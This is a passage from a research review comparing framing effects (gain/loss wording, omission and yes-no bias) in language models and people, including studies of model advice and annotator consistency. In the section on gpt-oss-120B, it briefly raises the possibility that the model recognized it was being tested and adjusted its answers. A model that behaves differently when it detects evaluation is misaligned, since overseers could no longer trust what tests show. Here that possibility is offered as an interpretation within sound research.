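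Seeing both wordings does not always reduce the framing effect either. The Benefits cards describe what each option keeps and the Worst case cards what it loses, so a model that opens both has read about the outcomes as gains and as losses. At the four-card limit, GPT-4o-mini opened Worst case in 95% of runs and Benefits in 86%, so it opened both in at least 81%. Its gap was still 66 points. In DeKay's experiment with people, by contrast, complete descriptions of both options cut the gap from about 24 points to 10. The two designs are not quite comparable, because DeKay changed the descriptions of the options themselves, while the cards left the original one-sided wording in place.

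The models also differed in which scenarios affected them. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the sure option in at least 89 of 90 runs in every scenario except the outbreak described in deaths, where it did so in 66. GPT-4o-mini was most affected by the reserve fund scenario, where it took the certain loss of $400,000 in only 19 of 90 runs. The fame of the outbreak problem or its mention of deaths might explain GPT-4.1's pattern, but neither explains GPT-4o-mini's.

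### The comparison with students

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original four scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, who made 792 decisions. The students chose how many cards to open, up to four.

| Cards opened | Sure option, gain scenarios | Sure option, loss scenarios | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 69% | 49% | 19 points | 8 to 30 |
| 2 or 3 | 66% | 70% | −4 points | −18 to 12 |
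| 4 | 67% | 61% | 6 points | −6 to 17 |

The students' results resemble the models', with a clear difference when they had little information and no clear difference when they had more. But every student saw the outbreak and the fund first, both described as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, both described as losses. The 19-point difference could therefore come from the wording, from students caring more about lives and money than about equipment and trees, or from the order of the questions.

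The order of the scenarios may also have affected how many cards the students read. In the first two scenarios, they opened all four cards in 54% of decisions and none or one in 28%. In the last two, they opened all four in 34% and none or one in 54%. Tired students would open fewer cards and might also choose differently. Students who opened many cards may also have been more careful to begin with. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore do not claim that reading cards reduced framing effects in the students, and they do not compare the size of the students' difference with the models' gaps. A version with random scenario order, both wordings for each topic and a fixed number of cards would allow both comparisons.

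### The same odds, different advice

People are more likely to describe a plan to a chatbot, mention the odds and ask what to do than to ask it to choose between a sure option and a gamble with the same average outcome. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of request in October 2026. In one of their 240 scenarios, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of her $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. One version mentions "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the other mentions "a 40% chance that it will not".

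Each scenario appeared in versions with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of a good outcome. The models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the plan's risk from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues ran all seven models at a temperature of zero.

The recommendation changed in 32.4% of comparisons. At least 92% of the 2,153 changes made the advice less favorable to the plan when the user mentioned the chance of failure. In 1,301 of them, the advice went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and in 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%, but a user who hears "no" instead of "uncertain" may well drop the plan.

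| Model | Recommendation changed | Reversed between yes and no | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

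GPT-4o-mini is an outlier, and the other six models average about 27%. The ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-4.1-mini changed its recommendation slightly less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its risk ratings changed three times as much.

The difference in risk ratings was largest when the plan was likely to fail. With a 20% chance of a good outcome, loss wording raised the average rating by 0.54 points. The increase fell to 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. A test that used only the 80% chance would have found about a fifth of the effect that appeared at 20%. Jones and Steinhardt's results with GPT-3 also depended on the probability, although their task was a choice between two programs.

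A model's 1-to-5 rating of its own advice may not match what readers notice. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked three people to rate 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model or wording produced them. The raters judged that answers to loss wording made the plan seem riskier (3.51 versus 3.24 on a five-point scale) and gave more direct guidance (3.55 versus 3.23). Their ratings showed no clear difference in how certain the answers sounded. The raters agreed only moderately, so the averages are more reliable than any single rating.

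The prompts in the main test followed a fixed template, so the models might have been reacting to the template itself. To check, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three times each. The recommendation changed in 34.2% of matched pairs, close to the 36.8% for the template versions of the same scenarios. Repeated answers to the same wording disagreed only about 7% of the time, so ordinary variation explains little of the effect.

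Rewriting the prompts as conversation did change which of the two models was steadier. In the conversational prompts, Claude changed its recommendation in 32.0% of pairs and Gemini in 14.1%. In the full set of template prompts, Gemini had changed more often than Claude (32.6% against 22.8%). The conversational prompts covered fewer scenarios, which may account for some of the difference.

### Restating the probabilities

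Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove the effect without retraining the models. Their method, probability canonicalization, replaces the user's statement of the odds with a standard sentence. If a plan has a 60% chance of success, both versions give the 60% chance of a good result and then the 40% chance of not getting one. On the 32 conversational scenarios, the share of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, and the difference in risk ratings nearly disappeared.

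Once the standard sentence is in place, the gain and loss prompts are identical, so any remaining disagreement must come from run-to-run variation. The 6.7% disagreement is close to the 7% found between repeated answers to the same conversational prompt. The experiment shows that the models give much the same answer to the same text, but it provides no evidence that seeing both probabilities makes them less sensitive to wording.

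The method could still be useful in practice. A company that builds an advice service could restate the odds in every request before the model sees it, so that two users with the same odds would get the same advice more often. The service would have to recognize statements of probability in ordinary writing, where people may say "most patients recover" or leave out one of the outcomes. The standard sentence also puts the good outcome first, which may itself tilt the advice. And as Zhang and colleagues point out, advice can be consistent and still be bad.

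A second method kept the two wordings but added an instruction to identify both probabilities before giving advice, and to ignore whether the user had described the outcome positively or negatively. This is a better test of whether a model can compensate for wording when asked. Changes fell by about a third, from 34.2% to 22.8%, so the models could follow the instruction to some extent, but most of the effect remained.

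Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, tried to make models more consistent on questions about fairness. They compared pairs of statements such as "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A", and found that a model's fairness score varied significantly depending on which one was used. Existing methods for reducing bias lowered average bias but often left this difference, while a method that encourages models to answer both forms the same way reduced it. They did not test gain and loss wording, so it is unknown whether the method would help with risky choices or advice.

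### When the choice stays the same but the probability moves

Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, takes a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option and the most probable one, rather than a written answer. It is meant for software that needs many quick decisions. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested it on several classic problems, including the disease problem, between 30 September and 5 October 2026.

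Framing barely affected Jev's choices. It chose the sure option in all 500 responses under gain wording and in 485 of 500 (97%) under loss wording. All 15 exceptions occurred when the gamble was listed first. The framing gap was therefore 3 percentage points, compared with 50 in the 1981 experiment.

The probabilities moved much more. Loss wording raised the average probability of the gamble by 32.5 points when the sure option came first and by 36.1 points when the gamble did, an average of 34.3. Jev's confidence scores show roughly where the probabilities started and ended. For two options, the score is

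confidence = 2 × (probability of the more likely option) − 1

Under gain wording, the average confidence was about 90%, which corresponds to a probability of 95% for the sure option and 5% for the gamble. Under loss wording, the average confidence was between 16% and 25%, which puts the gamble at around 40%. In most responses, the gamble's probability stayed below 50%, so the choice did not change.

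The 34-point rise applies only to the original problem. Imperatrice and colleagues also wrote an edited version with a sure option and a gamble of equal average value. Jev chose the sure option in all 1,000 responses to it, and loss wording lowered the probability Jev assigned to the gamble by an average of 10.7 points, the opposite of the human pattern. One scenario of each kind is too few to tell which result is typical. The results may differ because Jev learned the human answers to the disease problem from its training text, or because of some other difference between the two versions.

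It is also unclear what the probabilities mean here. TypeSafe trains Jev so that its probabilities match how often its answers are correct, but neither program in the disease problem is the correct answer. The shift still matters for software that uses the probabilities. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the probability of that option is at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. A change from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though automatic handling remains the most likely option.

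The same problem affects tests of ordinary chatbots. When a tester records only the more likely of two options, the result shows just which side of 50% the probability is on. A change in wording that raises the probability of the gamble from 5% to 45% would then appear to have no effect, while one that raises it from 49% to 51% would appear to reverse the choice completely.

This matters most at a temperature of zero, where a test with one scenario and one answer per wording is nearly useless for measuring the size of a framing effect. More scenarios help because some will be close to the 50% line, and a general shift will push those across it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the "uncertain" option also helped by registering shifts too small to turn a "yes" into a "no".

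Chandramouli and Gernand ran each prompt 30 times at a temperature of 1, so the share of runs in which a model chose the sure option estimates its probability of choosing that option. Jev's 3-point gap would have been about 34 points if Jev had picked options at random in proportion to its probabilities. When a developer makes a model's probabilities available, as TypeSafe does and OpenAI did with GPT-3, a tester can read them directly and needs far fewer runs.

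### Which models the tests cover

The early studies used GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard. Chandramouli and Gernand ran their tests in late 2026 but used older models, including three from OpenAI that date from July 2024 to April 2025. They used a newer model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to write their paraphrases, but did not test any Anthropic model. The newest general-purpose chatbots in these studies are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which Zhang and colleagues asked for advice on plans. None of the three was given Chandramouli and Gernand's choice between a sure option and a gamble.

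The results so far do not suggest that models become steadily less sensitive to framing with each generation. GPT-5 changed its advice slightly more often than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Qwen3-VL, which wrote out long reasoning before it answered, changed its advice least often, but still did in more than a fifth of comparisons. Ge and colleagues reported a sharper contrast between reasoning and conversational models, though the payoffs in their study actually changed from gains to losses. Even closely related models can differ widely. After reading four cards, GPT-4o had a gap of 6 points and GPT-4o-mini had a gap of 66. One model's results are therefore a poor guide to its successor's, so each new model needs to be tested separately.

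## Whether models' framing effects are larger than people's

Amplification means that a framing effect is larger in a model than in people given the same material. Whether a model shows amplification can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. The table shows this by comparing the 1981 students with an invented model that usually chooses the sure option. The odds ratio is the odds of choosing the sure option under gain wording divided by the odds under loss wording, and the log-odds difference is the logarithm of that ratio.

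| | Sure option, gain | Sure option, loss | Framing gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 points | (0.72/0.28) ÷ (0.22/0.78) ≈ 9.1 |
| Invented model | 98% | 80% | 18 points | (0.98/0.02) ÷ (0.80/0.20) ≈ 12.3 |

The model's effect is little more than a third of the students' in percentage points, but about a third larger in odds. The framing gap measures how much the wording changes the overall share of decisions, which matters most to people affected by those decisions. The odds ratio better measures how strongly the wording influences choices, because it accounts for the fact that a choice already at 80% can rise by only 20 points.

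Real results can disagree in the same way. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* reports four sets of results for GPT-3 on variants of the disease problem. In one set, GPT-3 chose the gamble 11.3% of the time when the prompt mentioned lives saved and 60.0% when it mentioned deaths. The 49-point gap is slightly smaller than the students', but the odds ratio of 11.8 is larger. In the other three sets, GPT-3's effect was smaller than the students' on both scales.

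Another problem is that Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by the standard deviation, is undefined when ratings don't vary within each wording. In the medicine question that Suri and colleagues gave to ChatGPT and to people, the human ratings differed by 0.6 points between wordings (*d* of roughly 0.85). ChatGPT's ratings differed by a full point, but it gave the same rating every time it saw a given wording, so *d* can't be calculated. The full point may also exaggerate the change, because if ChatGPT was rounding to whole numbers, a shift from 4.6 to 4.4 would have appeared as a drop from 5 to 4.

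### Omission bias and yes–no bias

The best-known claim of amplification comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared models with people on moral dilemmas and reported two biases. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing over acting, whatever the outcome. Yes–no bias is a tendency to favor one of those two answers, regardless of what it means in the question.

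A single question cannot separate a preference for answering "no" from a preference for doing nothing, because "no" usually also means doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a driver who has hit and badly injured a deer. In one situation, a friend who can kill the deer humanely is waiting for the driver's word. In the other, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. Lee and colleagues ask one question about each situation, and the table adds a reworded version of each question.

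| Situation | Question | "Yes" means | "No" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend is waiting | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | Act; the deer dies | Do nothing; the deer suffers |
| Friend is waiting | Will you leave your friend waiting? | Do nothing; the deer suffers | Act; the deer dies |
| Friend is about to act | Will you stop your friend? | Act; the deer suffers | Do nothing; the deer dies |
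| Friend is about to act | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Do nothing; the deer dies | Act; the deer suffers |

A driver who wants the deer's suffering to end answers the table's four questions, in order, yes, no, no, yes. One who always prefers to do nothing answers no, yes, no, yes. A respondent who is just drawn to the word "no" answers no to all four. Because "no" means acting in two questions and doing nothing in the other two, a bias toward the word cancels out in a count of how often the answers favor doing nothing.

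Yes–no bias is a framing effect, since the two questions about the waiting friend offer the same two courses of action in the same situation. Lee and colleagues also call omission bias a moral instance of framing, but that is less clear, because whether the friend is waiting or about to act is a fact about the situation. A person who thinks that causing harm is worse than allowing it can consistently choose to do nothing both times. Neither bias is a gain-loss effect, because the questions don't describe the same outcome as a gain in one version and a loss in the other.

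### Four studies of people and models

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative U.S. sample and to several models. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), a news article that includes an interview with Maier, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. The prompts asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a person would. In nine dilemmas about collective action, such as whether to save water during a drought, the models were more altruistic than the participants. The other 13 set the greater good against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. In these, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people. According to Dolan, this was true whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so the models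 were not just following rules.

The preregistered second study had 474 participants and reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The models again preferred to do nothing, and most also leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could reverse when a question was reworded. People's answers changed somewhat with the wording but did not lean toward "no". An earlier preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports 490 participants and identifies GPT-4o as the only model that did not lean toward "no".

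Textbook dilemmas can be remote from ordinary life, so the third study, also preregistered, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One type of conflict was whether to spend time with a partner or with friends. The study compared the models with 491 participants, and both biases appeared in the models again.

The last study looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version trained as a chatbot, and Centaur, which had further training on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed strong forms of both biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from training models to be chatbots.

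This is evidence against the idea that Llama simply picked up the two biases from its training text, since the base model should then have had them too. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model toward what the company and its users considered good chatbot behavior. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it covers only one model family and because chatbot training usually combines instruction tuning with training on preferences, either of which could be responsible.

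### The same biases in other models

Lee and colleagues tested omission bias on a larger scale, with 218 pairs of scenarios built like the two situations with the deer. A model that answers "no" to both questions in a pair has chosen inaction in both framings, even though the outcomes are opposite. They call this framing-invariant omission bias. Answering "yes" to both is action bias. If the model answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, it preferred the same outcome both times.

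| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

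In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini-2.0-flash had the least, but it answered "yes" to both questions so often that it was less consistent than the larger Llama and Qwen models.

These rates are higher than they would be for an ordinary set of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a model answer each scenario from five philosophical positions, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept only scenarios where at least two positions consistently favored opposite outcomes. Omission bias averaged about 30% on the scenarios they kept, compared with 17% on a random sample from the full pool of 657. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether the models' bias is larger than people's. Some of the apparent omission bias may also be a tendency to answer "no", because "no" means inaction in both questions of every pair.

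The team also tried four prompts for reducing the bias. The bias fell on average when a model reasoned step by step before answering, or first stated the relevant moral principle. It rose when the model had to imagine the reversed situation, and when the model gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, perhaps because the later reasoning defended the early "no". The two prompts that helped also produced more pairs of "yes" answers, so part of the gain came from replacing one inconsistency with another.

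*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the tendency to agree that survey researchers see in people, but it too found a pull toward "no," whether that answer signaled agreement or disagreement. In English, changing a question with neutral labels A and B into a yes/no question raised the number of "no" answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer models to find out what this lean consists of. In a question such as "Do you approve? Yes or no", a model might favor a particular word or a position in the list. To separate these effects, Huang asked both whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, and put each question with "yes" listed first and with "no" listed first.

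Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without a reasoning stage, had the largest apparent bias. With "yes" printed first, it endorsed a given course 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it required "yes" than when it required "no". Of this, 70 points came from the word and 21 from a preference for whichever option came last. With "no" printed first, the two pulls work against each other, leaving 70 − 21 = 49 points. (Huang could decode fewer of this model's answers than planned, so the exact figures are less secure.)

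GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same test, at 8 points. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, Luna favored the affirmative answer by 42 points, whether the question asked if it approved or if it opposed. Language models therefore don't consistently lean toward "no". The form of the question influenced every model Huang tested, but the direction and cause of the effect varied between models. Like Lee and colleagues, Huang did not test people for comparison.

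### Matching people and exceeding them

A model can respond to wording in the same way as people without responding more strongly. Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (latest version January 2026), using 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews, half clearly positive and half clearly negative. GPT-4 added a clause with the opposite sentiment to each statement. In their example, "I won the highest prize" continues "although I lost all my friends on the way". Five Mechanical Turk workers and eleven models then judged whether each extended statement was positive or negative overall.

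The added clause, about losing all one's friends, states a new fact rather than redescribing the prize. Lior and colleagues deliberately use a broad definition of framing that allows this. Under the narrower definition, which requires both versions to state the same facts, their WildFrame dataset measures how people and models weigh good news against bad, not a framing effect.

Their main result is that, across the statements, every model's shifts correlated with people's at 0.52 or higher. The GPT models matched people least, with 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4o, though the newer GPT-5-mini reached 0.61. Larger Llama and Mistral models matched people better than smaller ones, but the smaller Gemma model matched them better than the larger one.

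A correlation measures whether the statements that affect people more also affect a model more, but not how large the effects are. Suppose the added clause changes the judgment of 20%, 40% and 60% of people on three statements. A model that changes its answer 10%, 20% and 30% of the time has a correlation of 1 with people, but half their effect. A model that changes its answer 40%, 60% and 80% of the time also has a correlation of 1, but a larger effect than people. The GPT models' low correlations therefore don't show whether the clause affected them more or less than it affected people.

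Adding a positive clause to a negative statement changed more judgments than adding a negative clause to a positive one, both among the workers and in every model except GPT-4o.

Lior and colleagues also looked at statements on which all five workers agreed with each other but GPT-5-mini disagreed with them. The workers judged "I love it! But it's too expensive" to be positive, while the model judged it negative. When a statement about the trauma of childhood abuse ended with a clause about resilience and growth, the workers tended to judge it positive and the model judged it negative. The added clause thus affected GPT-5-mini's judgment more than people's in some cases and less in others. WildFrame is good evidence that models resemble people in this task, but it provides little support for the claim that models' framing effects are larger.

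### A decisive model and a divided population

The workers in WildFrame disagreed with one another more than the models did. Such differences make it hard to compare a model with a group of people. If a slight preference for doing nothing leads 60 out of 100 people to choose inaction, the group has a modest bias. One model with the same slight preference may choose inaction in all 100 runs, and so appear far more biased.

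Huang's analysis separates two quantities that a simple comparison mixes together. Let θ be the model's leaning toward an option, on a scale from −1 to 1, which Huang estimates from ratings rather than yes/no answers. Let *m* be how far a change of wording shifts the leaning, and *s* how gradually the choice responds to it. A small *s* describes a decisive model, whose choice jumps from one option to the other at the point of indifference. The log-odds of choosing the option are then

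(θ + *m*) / *s* under one wording, and (θ − *m*) / *s* under the other

and the difference between the two is 2*m*/*s*. A decisive model therefore has a larger log-odds difference than a hesitant one even if the wording shifts both by the same amount. Taking *m* = 0.1 for both:

| | Gap when indifferent (θ = 0) | Gap when leaning clearly (θ = 0.5) | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant (*s* = 0.5) | 10 points | 8 points | 0.4 |
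| Decisive (*s* = 0.05) | 76 points | 0 points | 4.0 |

A group of people behaves like the hesitant case, because its members start from different leanings. A tester will find huge amplification if the chosen problem is near the model's point of indifference, and none if the model has a clear view on it. Averaging the percentage-point gap over many scenarios largely solves this. If the scenarios range evenly from cases settled one way to cases settled the other, the average gap depends on *m* and not on *s*, because wording shifts the whole curve by the same distance however steep it is. The log-odds difference does depend on *s*, so the average gap is the safer measure for comparing a model with people.

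A model can have a small average bias and still be strongly affected by how a question is posed. GPT-5.4-mini, answering without a reasoning stage, seems to resist the wording of yes/no questions, since it had almost no bias even though it was close to indifferent on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but it was close to indifferent on only three dilemmas, and Huang's fit suggests that strong pulls toward "no" and toward the first option partly canceled each other out.

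This objection affects Cheung and colleagues' omission-bias result much more than their yes–no result. People have omission bias too, so models could choose inaction more often simply because they are more decisive about the same slight preference. But being more decisive cannot create a bias if wording does not shift a respondent's leaning at all (*m* = 0). When people have no lean toward "no" and a model has a clear one, the model's bias is larger on any sensible scale.

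The comparison of Llama versions has a similar weakness. A base model that answers indecisively would show little bias even if the wording shifted its leaning as much as it shifted the chatbot's. Chatbot training might therefore have made Llama more decisive rather than more biased. Setting the same temperature for both versions would not settle this, because Huang ran every model at a temperature of 1 and still found values of *s* from 0.03 to 0.95.

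### Memory and unstable answers

A person who answers both versions of a question may notice that they are equivalent and try to be consistent. A model can be given each version in a fresh session, with no memory of the other. Comparing people who saw both versions with a model given them in separate sessions would therefore exaggerate how large the model's framing effect is relative to people's. A near-zero framing effect in people is most convincing when each participant sees only one version of each dilemma.

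Giving the versions to separate groups, as in 1981, also has a drawback, because it does not show how many individuals would have changed their answer. With 72% of students choosing the sure option in one version and 22% in the other, the share who would have answered the two versions differently could be anywhere from 50% (if every change went in the usual direction) to 94%. Human data of this kind therefore has no exact counterpart to a rate of inconsistent pairs, such as the ones Lee and colleagues report, but the difference between average answers can be compared across models and people.

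Models' moral answers can also change for reasons unrelated to morality. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked models which people or animals a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and concluded that models might lean toward more uncompromising decisions than humans. The decisiveness just described could explain part of that difference. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' decisions, often reversing them.

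Takemoto's scenarios also placed certain kinds of victim under one label more often than the other, so a model that preferred "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer sparing certain people. When Oh and Demberg balanced the labels, some models no longer had clear preferences on several features and appeared to choose at random. They conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold.

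Their criticism does not undermine the yes–no bias, which is itself an instability of this kind. It is more serious for omission bias, where the size of the effect could depend on the prompt. Dolan reports that Cheung and colleagues found their results across several ways of prompting, which is somewhat reassuring. Huang also offers evidence that the models' judgments are steadier than their unstable answers suggest. When the models stated their decisions in their own words, models from two other families classified 99.3% of the answers identically. The decisions also agreed well with the leanings Huang had estimated from ratings (a typical correlation of 0.87).

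It is therefore fairly certain that several chatbots of 2024 had a yes–no bias that people lack, though Huang's results show that this claim should not be extended to newer models without testing each one. The chatbots in Cheung and colleagues' studies probably also chose inaction more often than people did, but it is unclear whether their underlying preference for inaction was stronger.

### What this means for gain and loss wording

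None of these results can replace a test of gain and loss wording, and the direct evidence that models respond to such wording more strongly than people do is weak. When given no extra information, five of the six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested had gaps above the 20 to 35 points usual in people. But those people answered different problems, and Chandramouli and Gernand's own students saw each topic in only one wording. Ge and colleagues found that conversational models were more sensitive than their human participants, but to a reversal of the payoffs themselves. On the original disease problem, Jev's gap of 3 points was far below the human gap.

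Even for one model and one problem, the size of the framing effect can depend on whether the prompt names it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When the prompt did not name the framing effect, the model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings, so there was hardly any gap. When the prompt named it, the model chose the sure option 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording. This 62-point gap is larger than the 1981 students' gap.

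Recall of the published percentages does not explain the 62-point gap, because the gap was larger, at 79 points, on invented scenarios unrelated to medicine. The model may have learned the general pattern of the effect and reproduced it when the prompt mentioned it, or it may have recognized that it was taking a test. The experiment does not show which. In either case, the 62-point gap is poor evidence of how the model would respond to a user who has never heard of framing.

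## Framing sensitivity among the people who label training data

Human labels can pass a framing effect on to a model only if annotators respond to wording. People in general do, but annotators judge what a model has written about a choice between a sure option and a gamble, rather than making the choice themselves. They usually do this for pay and often under detailed instructions.

Wording can influence an annotator through the item she judges (the user's request and the model's answers) or through the question the developer asks about it. In the item, one user might mention a 90% chance of survival and another a 10% chance of death. The question might be "Which answer is better?" or "Which answer is more helpful?" The effects of item wording may partly cancel out across a dataset because the wording varies, but the effect of the question does not, because the question is usually the same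 for every item.

### Similar prompts, different scores

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators' responses often do not reflect genuine preferences. They reanalyzed two public datasets, PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies during conversations, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Most preference datasets do not allow this kind of analysis, because developers rarely ask the same person to judge the same thing twice.

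The team used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists and identical prompts have a similarity of 1. They paired prompts that the same annotator had scored if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM, or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody scored an identical prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within an annotator's scores.

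| Dataset | Pairs compared | Inconsistent pairs | Rate for the median annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

These figures overstate how often annotators contradicted themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 70, the annotator scored two different replies to the same prompt and may have liked one better.

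Nearly all of the inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts, so they also provide almost no evidence about wording. In a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, about 54% to 55% were inconsistent, whether the prompts were only loosely similar (0.60) or identical (1.00). If wording had caused many of the differences, this rate should have fallen as the prompts became more alike.

The PluriHarms figure has a different problem. Its 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers themselves judged one prompt to be more harmful. One prompt, for example, asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, while its partner asks for days of abuse with injuries. In 106 comparisons, the annotator scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. That is a sensible judgment, but it still counts as an inconsistency, and such cases make up about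 44% of the 240. (The count of 106 uses the definition in the article's appendix. The main text defines the category differently, but that definition would produce far more than 240 inconsistencies.)

### Three pairs classed as equivalent

Ghafouri and colleagues classed the remaining three pairs as equivalent, so these offer a better test of wording.

| Subject of the two prompts | Comparisons | Average harm scores | Scores more than 30 points apart |
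|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One annotator gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0.

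The reactor prompts are similar but arguably not logically equivalent. The first asks how to override the boron controls by hand and raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms. The second asks for a plan to maximize power output by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reactor may still shut itself down if its operator ignores the alarms, but it may not if automatic shutdown is suppressed. An engineer might also legitimately want to maximize power output. These differences hardly justify scores of 100 and 0, but they could justify a smaller gap.

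The other two pairs are not strict rewordings either. One Goldman Sachs prompt asks which degrees are most common among senior executives, and the other asks where the chief executive went to college. Both questions are equally harmless, but they ask for different information. The app prompts are the closest to rewordings, but only one asks for "detailed steps", and only the other rules out exploiting the flaws. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

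Even if the paired prompts were exact rewordings, large differences in individual scores would not establish that wording had an effect. The average scores for the executive and app prompts hardly changed, so the individual differences roughly cancelled out. The wording may have affected people in opposite directions, or their scores may just have been unsteady. PluriHarms cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not repeat prompts to measure how much a person's scores vary when the wording stays the same. Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in one direction, of about 15 points, and its two versions are the least clearly equivalent.

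The team also ran a small survey in which 15 people scored two pairs of reworded prompts for harmfulness. The average score changed significantly in one pair but not in the other, and the average change was 17.7 points. Two participants (about 13%) changed their score by 15 points or more on at least one pair. These figures are hard to reconcile because the reported spread between the pairs implies that the average change in one of them was at least 26 points, which is nearly impossible if only two of the 15 people changed their score by 15 points or more. The survey was not designed as a controlled experiment, and it adds little to the other evidence.

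### Four explanations for an unstable score

An annotator may give the same thing two different scores for several reasons, not all of which involve framing. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response and illustrate them with 44 PRISM cases in which the same person gave clearly different scores to an identical prompt and reply from the same model.

| Type of response | What the score reflects | Example | Cases |
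|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion; the task simply requires an answer | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task or careless reading | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
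| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though it may not yet be settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

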